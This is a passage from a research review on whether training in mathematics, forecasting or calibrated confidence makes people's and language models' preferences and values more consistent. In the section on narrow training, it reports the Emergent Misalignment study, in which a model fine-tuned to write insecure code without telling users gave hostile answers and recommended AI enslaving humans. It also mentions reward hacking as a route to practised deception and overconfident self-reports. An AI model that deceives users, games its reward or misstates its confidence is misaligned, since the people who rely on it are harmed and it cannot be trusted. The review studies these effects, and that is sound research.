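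Withdrawing was the safe option as well as the right one, so the training could also have led students to choose it by making them more cautious. Sellier and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for how confident students were in their decisions. This only partly rules out caution, because a cautious person can be very confident that withdrawing is right. Even if the students reasoned better, a single decision can't show whether their preferences were more consistent with one another.

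### How transitive are people already?

Training can make people more consistent only if they are inconsistent to begin with. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober argue that much of the evidence for circular preferences, which psychologists long believed were common, rests on confusing them with changeable ones.

They illustrate this with a student, Jim, who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Two times in three, she picks the alumni center over the library. She also picks the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two times in three. Her preferences look circular because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking is transitive on any one day, but it changes from day to day.

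We can still test whether choices like hers could come from a changing but transitive ranking. If someone prefers A to B on 90% of occasions and B to C on 90%, then both preferences must hold together on at least 80% of occasions. On all of those occasions, a transitive person also prefers A to C. In general,

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

For Jim's adviser, with the alumni center as A, the library as B and the coffee shop as C, the right-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. She chooses the alumni center over the coffee shop one time in three, so she just passes. Another student's adviser picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Her usual choices fit the ranking A, B, C, but 70% is below the required 80%, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce her choices.

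Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to data from many earlier experiments on people and animals, including experiments designed to provoke cycles. Violations were about as rare as chance alone would produce. They conclude that preferences appear generally transitive.

However, the test is lenient towards erratic choosers. Someone who tosses a fair coin every time passes easily, because 1/2 is more than 1/2 + 1/2 − 1 = 0. Someone whose preferences are circular also passes if they choose against them at least a third of the time. Their rates could be 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the same as those of Jim's adviser. Passing therefore shows only that transitive preferences could explain the choices.

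Counting cycles has problems too. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks options numbered from 0 to 101 and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is that she prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, which runs through 1. If it is that she prefers 0 to 101, there are 100 cycles, one through each number in between. In both cases, changing one answer would make her preferences transitive. So a course that reduced someone's cycles from 100 to one might have made them barely more consistent.

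If people's preferences are as transitive as this evidence suggests, training can't make them much more so. Studies of schooling have therefore used a more sensitive measure, which accounts for how costly each contradiction is.

### Does schooling make choices more consistent?

In 2012 the economists Hyuncheol Bryant Kim, Syngjoo Choi, Booyuel Kim and Cristian Pop-Eleches began a trial of financial support for girls at secondary school in Malawi. *The Impact of Secondary Education on Economic Decision-Making in Malawi*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes the results for 2,812 girls in grades 9 and 10. Girls in randomly selected classrooms received a year's tuition and a cash stipend, together worth about $70, on condition that they stayed in school. Four years later, the researchers asked the girls in the trial to divide money between risky options and between earlier and later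 dates.

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of randomised trials in economics, lists earlier experiments as the model for these tasks. Such experiments usually score consistency with Afriat's index, the largest share of the budget that can be kept while removing every contradiction between choices. For example, a girl might divide money between a red account and a blue one before a coin toss decides which account pays out. In the first round, a blue dollar costs as much as two red dollars, and her budget would buy 100 red dollars. She spends it all on 20 red and 40 blue dollars (20 + 2 × 40 = 100). In the second round, the prices are reversed, and she takes 40 red and 20 blue.

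She could have bought her second choice in the first round for 40 + 2 × 20 = 80, with 20 left over. She could also have bought her first choice in the second round for 80. She rejected the cheaper combination both times, so if more money is better, no utility function can explain both choices. If her budgets were cut to just under 80%, she could not afford the rejected combinations and the contradiction would disappear, so she scores 0.8. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1.

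Girls who had been in grade 9 scored 3.3 percentage points higher than the comparison group on the risk measure and 3.1 points higher on the time measure. J-PAL also reports these gains as about 4%, which implies that the comparison group averaged a little over 80 out of 100. Changes in the girls' preferences, cognitive abilities and personality accounted for only about a third of the improvement. Girls who had been in grade 10 showed no improvement.

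The support may have worked through schooling, money or both. The ninth-graders became much less likely to drop out and more likely to pass the national exam, while the tenth-graders, who received the same support, saw no such benefits. This suggests that schooling made the difference, though we can't tell which part of it. The trial didn't give any of the girls extra teaching in statistics or economics.

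A natural experiment found that extra schooling did not improve people's decisions. In 1972 England raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 for people born after 1 September 1957. In *Education, Decision Making, and Economic Rationality*, Banks, Carvalho and Perez-Arce surveyed 2,700 people born on either side of that date and gave each 25 choices about risk with real money at stake. The people who had to stay in school longer ended up with more education, better qualifications and different incomes, but their decisions were no better and, in general, no different.

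Both results may be right. The Malawian girls made their choices four years after the support, while the English participants left school decades before the survey, so an early benefit could have faded. The schooling also came at different ages and in very different countries. But one group improved by about three points and two groups showed no effect, so these results don't justify expecting general education to make people's choices much more consistent.

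### Forecasters and doctors

Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, which is the sort of feedback a Brier score provides, and their probabilities of rain are well calibrated. But Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are overconfident when answering general-knowledge questions. Years of practice at giving honest probabilities for one kind of event evidently don't guarantee good calibration on other questions, let alone consistent preferences.

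In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave laboratory tests to superforecasters, the most accurate participants in a large tournament on predicting world events. The tests measured coherence, consistency and the ability to tell different cases apart. On each measure, the superforecasters did as well as, and sometimes better than, less accurate forecasters and undergraduates without forecasting experience.

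This shows that accuracy and consistency tend to go together in people, but not that practising forecasting makes them more consistent. The organisers picked superforecasters for their accuracy. People who check their reasoning carefully would probably forecast well and also avoid contradicting themselves on a laboratory test, and they may have had that habit long before the tournament. To separate the effect of training from that of selection, researchers would have to randomly assign people to forecasting practice and then test whether their choices are consistent on an unrelated task.

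Evidence from medicine suggests that people can get better at statistical reasoning and still choose inconsistently when the same facts are worded differently. Medical students improved at statistical reasoning in the Michigan study. But Morewedge and colleagues cite a 1982 experiment in which physicians, like untrained patients, reversed their preferences between treatments depending on whether they read about survival or mortality. If 90 out of 100 patients survive an operation, then 10 out of 100 die. Any doctor would work this out if asked, but nothing about the choice prompts them to do it. The comparison is loose because the studies tested different people several years apart.

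### Philosophers and moral verdicts

Philosophers come closer than statisticians to training for moral consistency. Many spend years comparing moral cases, asking which differences matter and looking for principles that fit. We would therefore expect them, more than any other profession, to be able to give the same verdict however a case is presented.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested in 2012 and 2015 whether the order of questions affects philosophers' moral judgments, using the kind of case philosophers know best. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. People tend to judge turning the trolley more harshly if they have just considered pushing the man. The order should make no difference, but in the 2012 study it affected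 philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Morewedge and colleagues write that philosophers trained in logic showed the same reversals as academics without such training.

The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, such as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect. This is a problem for the idea that stating a rule makes verdicts consistent. A philosopher who judges the cases first and then picks a rule to fit them will have a rule that agrees with her verdicts, but she might have reached a different rule and different verdicts if she had seen the cases in another order.

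In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a choice between two programmes for fighting a disease, with the same outcomes described either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers, including those who said they were experts on the issues, were again swayed as much as other academics. Making people wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects.

People weren't randomly assigned to study philosophy, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the training precisely. But people who enjoy careful moral argument are more likely to enter the field, which should have helped the philosophers, and they still did no better than other academics. The results cover only a handful of difficult dilemmas, and philosophers might be more consistent on ordinary ones, such as whether Anna and Ben were each wrong to read their sister's diary.

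There is very little direct evidence on whether training in statistics or numeracy affects moral consistency. A straightforward test would randomly assign students to a statistics course or another course, and both before and after the course give them pairs of moral cases that differ only in names, wording or order. Until someone runs a good study like this, the best guide is that statistics training helps people notice when a statistical rule applies, and most differences of wording in a moral question don't require a statistical rule.

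### Would a model be any different?

If models learn as people do, the main skill they carry over from mathematics should be calculation, which helps with gambles but hardly at all with moral dilemmas that contain no numbers. Training on probabilities might also remove errors like the one in the Linda problem. Training should do much less to stop answers from changing with the wording of a question.

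Language models get much more practice than the people in these experiments did, so the comparison may not hold. The lessons in Fong's first experiment took 25 minutes, and the detective game took about an hour. A model in RLVR attempts a huge number of problems and gets a verdict on each. The game worked better than the video, apparently because it gave feedback and practice, so RLVR might have a larger effect. But weather forecasters also get feedback for years and are still poorly calibrated on other questions, so more practice could strengthen a skill without making it broader.

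A model can also start with a crude inconsistency that few people have, such as answering "A" whether it stands for the $3,000 or the car. Training might remove this habit easily, but the human studies provide little evidence about that, because their participants didn't have the habit before training.

Another difference is that a philosopher remembers her earlier verdicts. After condemning pushing the man, she may condemn turning the trolley partly to be consistent. If researchers put the two cases to a model in separate conversations, its first verdict can't influence its second. The order of the options within a single question could still affect its answers, but that is a different problem and may need a different solution.

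Researchers can also avoid the selection problem that affects much of the human evidence by running controlled training on a single model, since no subjects drop out. Of the 31 chemistry students whom Lehman and colleagues tested at the start of the Michigan study, 13 had left the programme two years later, and those who left tended to have lower scores.

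## How far does training on mathematics change a model outside mathematics?

Several groups have tested models on other tasks before and after training them on mathematics. Most measured skills, such as programming and following instructions. Skill is different from consistency, but these tests show how far the effects of the training spread. If training on mathematics doesn't even help a model with logic puzzles, we have less reason to expect it to make the model's verdicts on Anna and Ben consistent with each other.

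Other researchers have tracked a model's opinions during training. Their experiments matter because many reasoning models learn mathematics by imitating a stronger model's solutions, and may learn more than mathematics from those solutions.

### Skills that improve and skills that suffer

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 reasoning models with the models their developers started from, using twelve tests. Four tests consist of mathematics problems. Four require reasoning in other areas: graduate-level science, programming, planning, and exams for health workers. The remaining four require little reasoning, and include answering questions about a passage, following precise instructions, and telling facts from invented statements.

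To measure transfer, the researchers first work out the gain on each test in proportion to the starting score:

gain = (score after − score before) / score before.

The Transferability Index for a group of tests is the average gain in that group divided by the average gain in mathematics, times 100. If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other reasoning scores rise by 10%, the index is 20. A negative index means the model got better at mathematics and worse at the other tasks.

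Huan and colleagues list index values for 15 models, and 14 of the 15 are positive on the other reasoning tests. On the tests that require little reasoning, all nine models that learned from worked solutions through supervised fine-tuning got worse, while five of the six that learned through reinforcement learning improved.

These models also differ in size, data and starting point, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized base model from Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR). For SFT, a larger model wrote solutions, and Qwen learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. Qwen's score on a 2024 competition for strong American high-school students rose from 13% to 52% with SFT and to 56% with RLVR.

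SFT made the model much worse at tasks outside mathematics. Its score for following instructions fell from 69% to 42%, and its score for spotting invented statements fell from 36% to 2%. Guessing would score about 50% on the second test, so 2% suggests that the model had mostly stopped giving a usable verdict.

SFT may have done harm by teaching the model to treat ordinary requests like hard mathematics problems. In one example, a user wanted an email telling his boss that he was quitting, with a title in double angle brackets. The researchers compared each trained model's reply, piece by piece, with what the base model would have favoured. The reinforcement learning version departed from the base model's ranking in 14 places and the SFT version in 158. The SFT departures were often words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the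 weights, was also fifty times higher for SFT, which may explain some of the damage.

After reinforcement learning, none of the eight scores outside mathematics fell. The index was about 80 for other reasoning and 29 for the tests that require little reasoning. But these values probably make the transfer look broader than it was, because a test with a very low starting score can dominate the average. Qwen's score for answering questions about a passage rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a gain of 182%. The average gain on the other three tests that require little reasoning was only 8%. Without the passage test, the index for this group would fall from 29 to about 5.

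The index can also be misleading when a model's gain in mathematics is very small, because the calculation divides by that gain. Another SFT version of Qwen was trained to imitate solutions without long working. It lost less on the tests that require little reasoning than the version trained with long working, but its index was −250 instead of −41 because it gained much less in mathematics.

### The same training data a year later

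Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model again on nearly the same mathematics problems. The table gives some of the scores from both studies, in per cent. The 2025 columns come from Huan and colleagues and the 2026 columns from Cheng and colleagues. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning.

| Test | Base, 2025 | SFT, 2025 | RL, 2025 | Base, 2026 | SFT, 2026 | RL, 2026 |
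|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 |
| Spotting invented statements | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 63.5 |

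In both studies, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on mathematics made models worse at programming, following instructions and spotting invented statements. The benefits of reinforcement learning are less consistent. In the 2026 study, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores on eight of the fourteen tests outside mathematics and lowered them on the other six, including tests of following instructions and using software tools.

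After reinforcement learning, Qwen scores about 66% on planning in both studies, but the base model scores 10.7% in the first and 54.3% in the second. The two teams ran the test differently, and the first team's version may have made it hard for a base model to give an answer that counted. If the base model had scored 54.3% in the first study too, the index for other reasoning in that study would have been about 14 instead of about 80.

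Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised its scores on four of the fourteen other tests and lowered them on ten, although many of the changes were small. SFT lowered its scores on all fourteen. Gemma improved much less at mathematics than Qwen did, so there was less improvement that could have carried over to the other tests.

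Another study gives further reason to think that some of the apparent transfer is just a base model learning to answer questions. In *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from 79.7% to 92.2% on school science questions, and from 54.8% to 63.9% on questions about logical arguments. But the ordinary assistant version of the same model scored 93.3% and 65.4%. So on these two tests, training on mathematics improved the base model about as much as general assistant training did.

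For the same reason, almost any training in answering questions might make a base model's choices between the money and the car more consistent.

### Longer working

Zhou and colleagues compared five kinds of mathematical training and found that the effect depended heavily on the training material. They trained one small model on short worked solutions, mixed with general conversation to preserve its ability to talk to users. On six of eight reasoning tests outside mathematics, it did worse than the same model trained only on conversation. A version trained on solutions with snippets of computer code also did worse on six.

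Continuing pretraining on mathematical text worked somewhat better, improving one model on six of the eight tests and another on four. A model trained on about ten million questions and answers in mathematics, science and engineering also improved on four.

By contrast, training on only 817 long solutions, in which the writer checks and corrects the working, raised the scores of a model called LIMO on all six tests outside mathematics. Its score on logic puzzles rose from 26.4% to 44.5%. Huan and colleagues also tested LIMO and found that it got better at other kinds of reasoning but slightly worse at tasks that require little reasoning.

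The benefit seems to come more from the length of the worked solutions than from the mathematics. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten the solutions used to train s1.1, a model much like LIMO, and then trained a new model on the same problems with the shorter solutions. The new model did worse than the untrained one on five of the six tests outside mathematics. On questions about logical arguments, it wrote about 210 tokens (pieces of text) per answer, compared with about 410 for the untrained model and about 2,300 for LIMO.

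Training on long solutions teaches a model to think for longer, which also helps it with other problems. If longer thinking also makes its value judgments more consistent, most of that gain should disappear when the model has to answer without reasoning first. Asking the original model to write out its reasoning might also produce much of the gain without any further training.

### Logic puzzles

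In one large study, training on mathematics made some models worse at logic puzzles, even though these should be among the easiest tasks for such training to improve. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, used only reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with half a billion to 72 billion weights on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The models improved on mathematics tests they hadn't seen, but their scores in programming and science stayed nearly flat.

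The logic test used zebra puzzles. A typical puzzle has several people in a row, each with a different nationality and job, and the solver has to work out who does what from clues such as "the plumber is next to the Polish person". The larger models got worse at these puzzles as training went on, most clearly those with 14 billion weights. Tan and colleagues think that intensive training on mathematics may interfere with other kinds of reasoning.

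LIMO, which has 32 billion weights, got much better at the same kind of puzzle. The difference may be partly due to answer length. LIMO averaged about 2,700 tokens per puzzle and was allowed about 8,000, whereas Tan and colleagues stopped their models at about 4,000. If reinforcement learning made the larger models write more, some may have reached the limit before finishing, but the study doesn't show whether this happened.

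Training on mathematics made models better at mathematics in all these studies, and both studies that compared the methods directly found that large-scale SFT damages more skills than reinforcement learning does. The studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning improves other skills. This is partly because some starting models could already answer questions properly and others couldn't, and probably also because of how much room each model had to work out its answers. The choice of model matters too. When Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Gemma on the same problems, Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma got worse at planning and better at using tools.

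### Choosing a strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain these mixed results by dividing a model's response into two steps. The model first picks a strategy, such as simplifying an equation or searching through every case, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to pick strategies that work on the training problems. The model then also picks those strategies more often on similar tasks, whether or not they suit those tasks.

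Suppose that on some new kind of problem a model calculates 50% of the time, searches through cases 30% of the time, and relies on a remembered example 20% of the time. In mathematics training, calculating and searching work equally well and remembering doesn't. In the idealised version of their theory, the model then stops using remembered examples and keeps the other two in their original proportions:

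calculate: 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%; search: 0.3 / 0.8 = 37.5%.

The chance of picking the right strategy rises from 30% to 37.5% if only searching solves the new problem, but falls from 20% to zero if only a remembered example does. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model keeps only the strategies that the worked solutions use most, even if others would also have solved the problems. This may be why SFT tends to do more damage.

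To test whether strategies change, Cheng and colleagues collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen both before and after reinforcement learning, and had another model sort them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy that didn't appear among the 16 earlier answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new, but they might also have appeared before training if the researchers had collected more answers.

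The narrower range of strategies fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes a model less random. If this extended to value questions, a model that used to judge lies sometimes by their consequences and sometimes by a rule might settle on one approach, and its verdicts would agree more often. But all 240 questions had right answers. It isn't clear which strategy the training would favour on a question without one, or whether such a question would resemble the training problems enough to be affected.

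### Refusing harmful requests

Cheng and colleagues also tested how well models handle requests they may need to refuse, which comes closer to testing values. Qwen scored 74.0% before training, 24.5% after SFT on mathematics and 66.3% after reinforcement learning. Gemma scored 77.1% before training, 48.9% after SFT and 75.9% after reinforcement learning.

Training on mathematics can change how a model responds to harmful requests, even when the training data are unrelated to them. It is less clear that the training changed which requests the model would help with. The researchers cut off answers to this test at about 4,000 tokens. On a science test with the same limit, both SFT models scored zero, which suggests that they often failed to produce a usable answer. A model whose answer is cut off before it refuses may look less safe even if it is no more likely to help.

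### Where a model's opinions come from

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) directly tracked the opinions of four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families as they trained them. They paused training regularly to ask each model 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion, including whether the country should close its gates to immigrants. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The researchers checked 100 of these judgments and agreed with 92.

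SFT changed the models' opinions quickly, and the direction depended on the data. Developers use both datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration. WildChat contains real conversations between users and an older OpenAI model that often avoided taking sides. After SFT on WildChat, the smallest Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, with nearly all of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca consists of artificial tasks and agreeable answers. SFT on Alpaca raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and hardly changed the share of neutral ones.

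Preference training usually changed much less. DPO on a popular dataset moved the share of each kind of answer by at most 13 points on the three topics in the paper's main comparison. But SimPO, a variant of DPO, raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points, so the researchers' description of the drift from preference training as minimal doesn't fit every case.

This seems to be because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually take the same side and differ in style. When Bhatia and colleagues created 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and marked the supportive one as better, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. The older method, which uses a reward model, still had almost no effect, probably because it penalises the model for moving far from its starting point.

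By the same reasoning, RLVR on mathematics should leave a model's opinions mostly unchanged, since grading algebra answers as right or wrong doesn't reward any position on immigration. This is only a prediction, because Bhatia and colleagues didn't test RLVR or any mathematical training.

A change in opinions can also look like a change in consistency. A model that learns from WildChat to stay neutral on every question about immigration will give the same answer however someone words the question, so it would do well on a consistency test even though it has only learned to avoid taking sides.

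### Values that come with worked solutions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built eleven training sets from survey questions that two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answer differently. They raised one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100% across the sets, in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models on these sets, using SFT alone or SFT followed by DPO, reinforcement learning or both.

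The main measure is an agreement score. If a model gives the typical Democratic answer to 60 questions and the typical Republican answer to 40, its score for Democrats is 60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6. On questions that the training covered, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data when they answered directly. For example, a model trained on 70% Democratic answers would typically give the Democratic answer more than 70% of the time. The political lean also spread, more weakly, to survey questions that the training hadn't covered.

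When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their answers stayed close to the mixture in the data. Reasoning therefore made them less one-sided but did not remove the lean. It may also have made their answers less uniform, since a model that sides with Democrats 70% of the time is less predictable than one that nearly always does.

A second round of SFT on balanced data could bring any of the models back to the political middle, but DPO on the same data left a strongly Republican or Democratic model close to where it started. A developer who adds reinforcement learning or preference training after SFT therefore can't assume that it will remove the opinions the model learned during SFT.

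The last experiment is the most relevant to mathematics. Liu and colleagues chose pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings and had each teacher answer 5,000 questions from an ordinary test. The three tests they used covered school mathematics word problems (GSM8K), what pronouns refer to, and general knowledge. They then trained smaller student models on the teachers' answers and gave the students the opinion survey. None of the training questions asked for an opinion about politics, education or religion.

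The students still differed in the same direction as their teachers. If a student of the Democratic-leaning teacher scored 0.55 for agreement with Democrats and a student of the Republican-leaning teacher scored 0.45, the gap would be 0.10. The average gap was positive for all three tests, including the mathematics problems, and for all three students, even those from a different model family than the teacher. The effect was weakest in the smallest Qwen model and also depended on how the researchers had trained the teacher.

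The teachers in this experiment had deliberately one-sided opinions, and the students had only one to three billion weights. The effect could be much larger or smaller when a large commercial model teaches a large student. The experiment also doesn't explain how a student picks up a political lean from an arithmetic problem. But it does show that a student can pick up a teacher's values from data that doesn't mention them.

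In the SFT experiment by Huan and colleagues, Qwen imitated solutions from a larger "teacher" model, and the researchers kept only those with the right answer. Many reasoning models are trained in much the same way. Filtering removes mistakes in mathematics, but it would not obviously remove traces of the teacher's opinions. If a reasoning model trained this way has more consistent values than its base model, it may have copied them from a consistent teacher. To test this, researchers could train one student on solutions from a teacher with consistent values and another on solutions to the same problems from a teacher with inconsistent values. If mathematics itself is responsible, both students' values should become more consistent by about the same amount.

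### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example of narrow training changing a model's general behaviour is *Emergent Misalignment*, by Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025). They used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. On a selected set of these questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful or hostile answers.

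This didn't happen when the researchers trained the model on secure code instead, or when the code had the same security holes but the user had asked for them for a computer security class. So the cause was probably the examples' implication that the assistant harms people who trust it.

Correct solutions to mathematics problems imply nothing of the kind, and they resemble the secure code more than the insecure code. The experiment shows that narrow training can change a model's values broadly, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary mathematics training does so. The risk might be greater if a faulty program rewarded the model for tricks that only looked like correct answers, because the model would then be practising a kind of deception.

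The change also made GPT-4o less consistent. It never gave hostile answers to these questions before the training, but it gave them about one time in five afterwards. If training on mathematics did affect a model's values, it could likewise leave the model with a mixture of old and new behaviour instead of a coherent set of preferences.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to train a model on mathematics, logic or forecasting and measure how consistent its preferences or moral verdicts are before and after. In work on gambles, researchers have compared Olmo models at different stages of training. A brief search found no other experiment of this kind, but it could have missed one.

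The experiment would need little beyond what Cheng and colleagues already did. Researchers could take a model that already follows instructions, such as Gemma, and train one copy on mathematics with SFT and another with reinforcement learning. They could ask all three models to choose between the money and the car in both orders, to compare hospital beds with parks, and to judge Anna and Ben for reading their sisters' diaries.

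Researchers should have each model answer every question many times, both directly and after writing out its reasoning, to distinguish a real change in its choices from the effects of deliberation and reduced randomness. They should also train a version on programming to see whether any effects are specific to mathematics.

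## Does training on forecasts or calibrated confidence make a model's beliefs coherent?

Training with a right-or-wrong reward can make a model more accurate but less well calibrated. Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to train a small base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 15,000 mathematics problems, then asked it how confident it was in its answers. On five sets of questions unlike the training problems, its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 52.5%, but its stated confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right.

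The researchers measured this with the expected calibration error. They sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and found the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30. On the five sets of questions, the error rose from 0.45 to 0.49. On mathematics, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26, but only because the model got more problems right. Its average confidence seems to have risen slightly, from about 95% to 99%.

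Another model, trained on general-knowledge questions, was right 63% of the time after RLVR and had a Brier score of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would also score 0.37, because the squared gap is 0 for each right answer and 1 for each of the 37% that are wrong. The trained model's confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. It had apparently learned to report certainty for nearly every answer.

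The reward doesn't discourage overconfidence. If a model can narrow a date down to one of ten years, a guess earns 0.1 on average and "I don't know" earns 0. A lucky guess also earns as much as an answer the model has checked. This explains why training doesn't correct overconfidence, but not why it grows. The model never had to state its confidence during RLVR, so the growth must be a side effect.

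### Rewarding honest confidence

To correct this, Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, uses the reward described earlier, which subtracts the Brier score of the model's stated confidence from the usual reward of 1 or 0. If the model honestly states its chance q of being right, its average reward is q², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The logarithmic score, another common choice, also rewards honest probabilities, but it would not work here because it can favor a deliberately wrong answer. If the model states confidence p, the penalty is −ln p for a right answer and −ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best answer has a 50% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and states 50%, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0%, its reward is 0. With the Brier penalty, the expected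 reward for the honest answer is 0.25, while the reward for the deliberately wrong one is still 0.

The table shows the effect of each kind of training. HotpotQA is the general-knowledge set, where each question comes with eight paragraphs of text. The researchers removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, so low confidence was often justified. "Other" is an average over six question sets for the HotpotQA models and five for the mathematics models.

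| Training | Accuracy, trained subject | Calibration error, trained subject | Accuracy, other | Calibration error, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA comparison) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics comparison) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
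| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR barely reduced accuracy on the trained subject and made the model much better calibrated there. It also cut calibration error on unfamiliar questions by about half. But the remaining error of 0.21 is still large, roughly what a model would get if it claimed 77% confidence on average and was right 56% of the time.

The researchers also tried a short round of SFT before RLCR on mathematics, using analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek R1. This further reduced the error on unfamiliar questions, to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell to 43.8%, below the untrained model's.

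RLCR models write about their uncertainty before stating a confidence, so the improvement could come from the training or from this extra writing. Damani and colleagues tested the two separately. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to discuss its uncertainty. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without the discussion and 0.03 with it. On unfamiliar questions, training lowered the error from 0.46 to 0.26 without the discussion, and adding the discussion lowered it to 0.21. So most of the benefit came from the training. All four versions could still work out their answers in writing, so the test doesn't show how well calibrated the model would be if it had to answer immediately.

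These results concern calibration, but a model can be calibrated on average and still contradict itself. To test coherence directly, the researchers asked the model the same question many times, collected its different answers, and added up its average confidence in each. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 100%. A model that answers "Paris" with 80% confidence on one attempt and "Lyon" with 70% on another has a total of 150%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 100%. On unfamiliar datasets, they exceeded 100%, though by much less than the RLVR model's.

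### What a model states and what it represents

A model that outputs "100%" as its confidence may still contain information about its reliability that this number doesn't reflect. We can look for this information in the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it generates. We can also train a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

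Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with two ways of getting confidence from their RLVR models: the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, and a probe. They scored each method by how often it gave a right answer a higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.50. On HotpotQA, the RLVR model's stated confidence scored 0.50, the probe 0.55 and the word probabilities 0.72, so the model's output contained a useful signal that was missing from its stated confidence. On mathematics, the probe did better than the word probabilities, scoring 0.65 against 0.52.

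Stated confidence after RLCR scored 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.67 on mathematics, close to the better of the word probabilities and the probe in both cases. This would make sense if RLCR mostly taught the model to report what it already represented. On unfamiliar questions, however, the stated confidence of the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA scored 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the word probabilities and 0.53 for the probe. RLCR may therefore also have taught the model to assess its answers better, or the relevant information may have been in a form that a simple probe misses.

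A signal that ranks answers well need not be a probability. The word probabilities on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.36, almost as bad as that of the stated confidence, because the model had usually reached an answer in its working and then assigned near certainty to the words when it wrote that answer out. A probe also finds whatever predicts right answers, whether or not the model uses it. The earlier finding that internal confidence drives a model's decision to abstain suggests that models do use some such signal. But these internal signals may not obey the laws of probability with one another, so the RLVR model could have good internal signals of which answers are likely to be wrong without having anything like a coherent set of beliefs.

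### Practice on real events

The questions in these experiments already had answers. Forecasting is harder to learn from, because a good forecast often looks bad afterwards. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and it doesn't rain, her forecast may still have been right.

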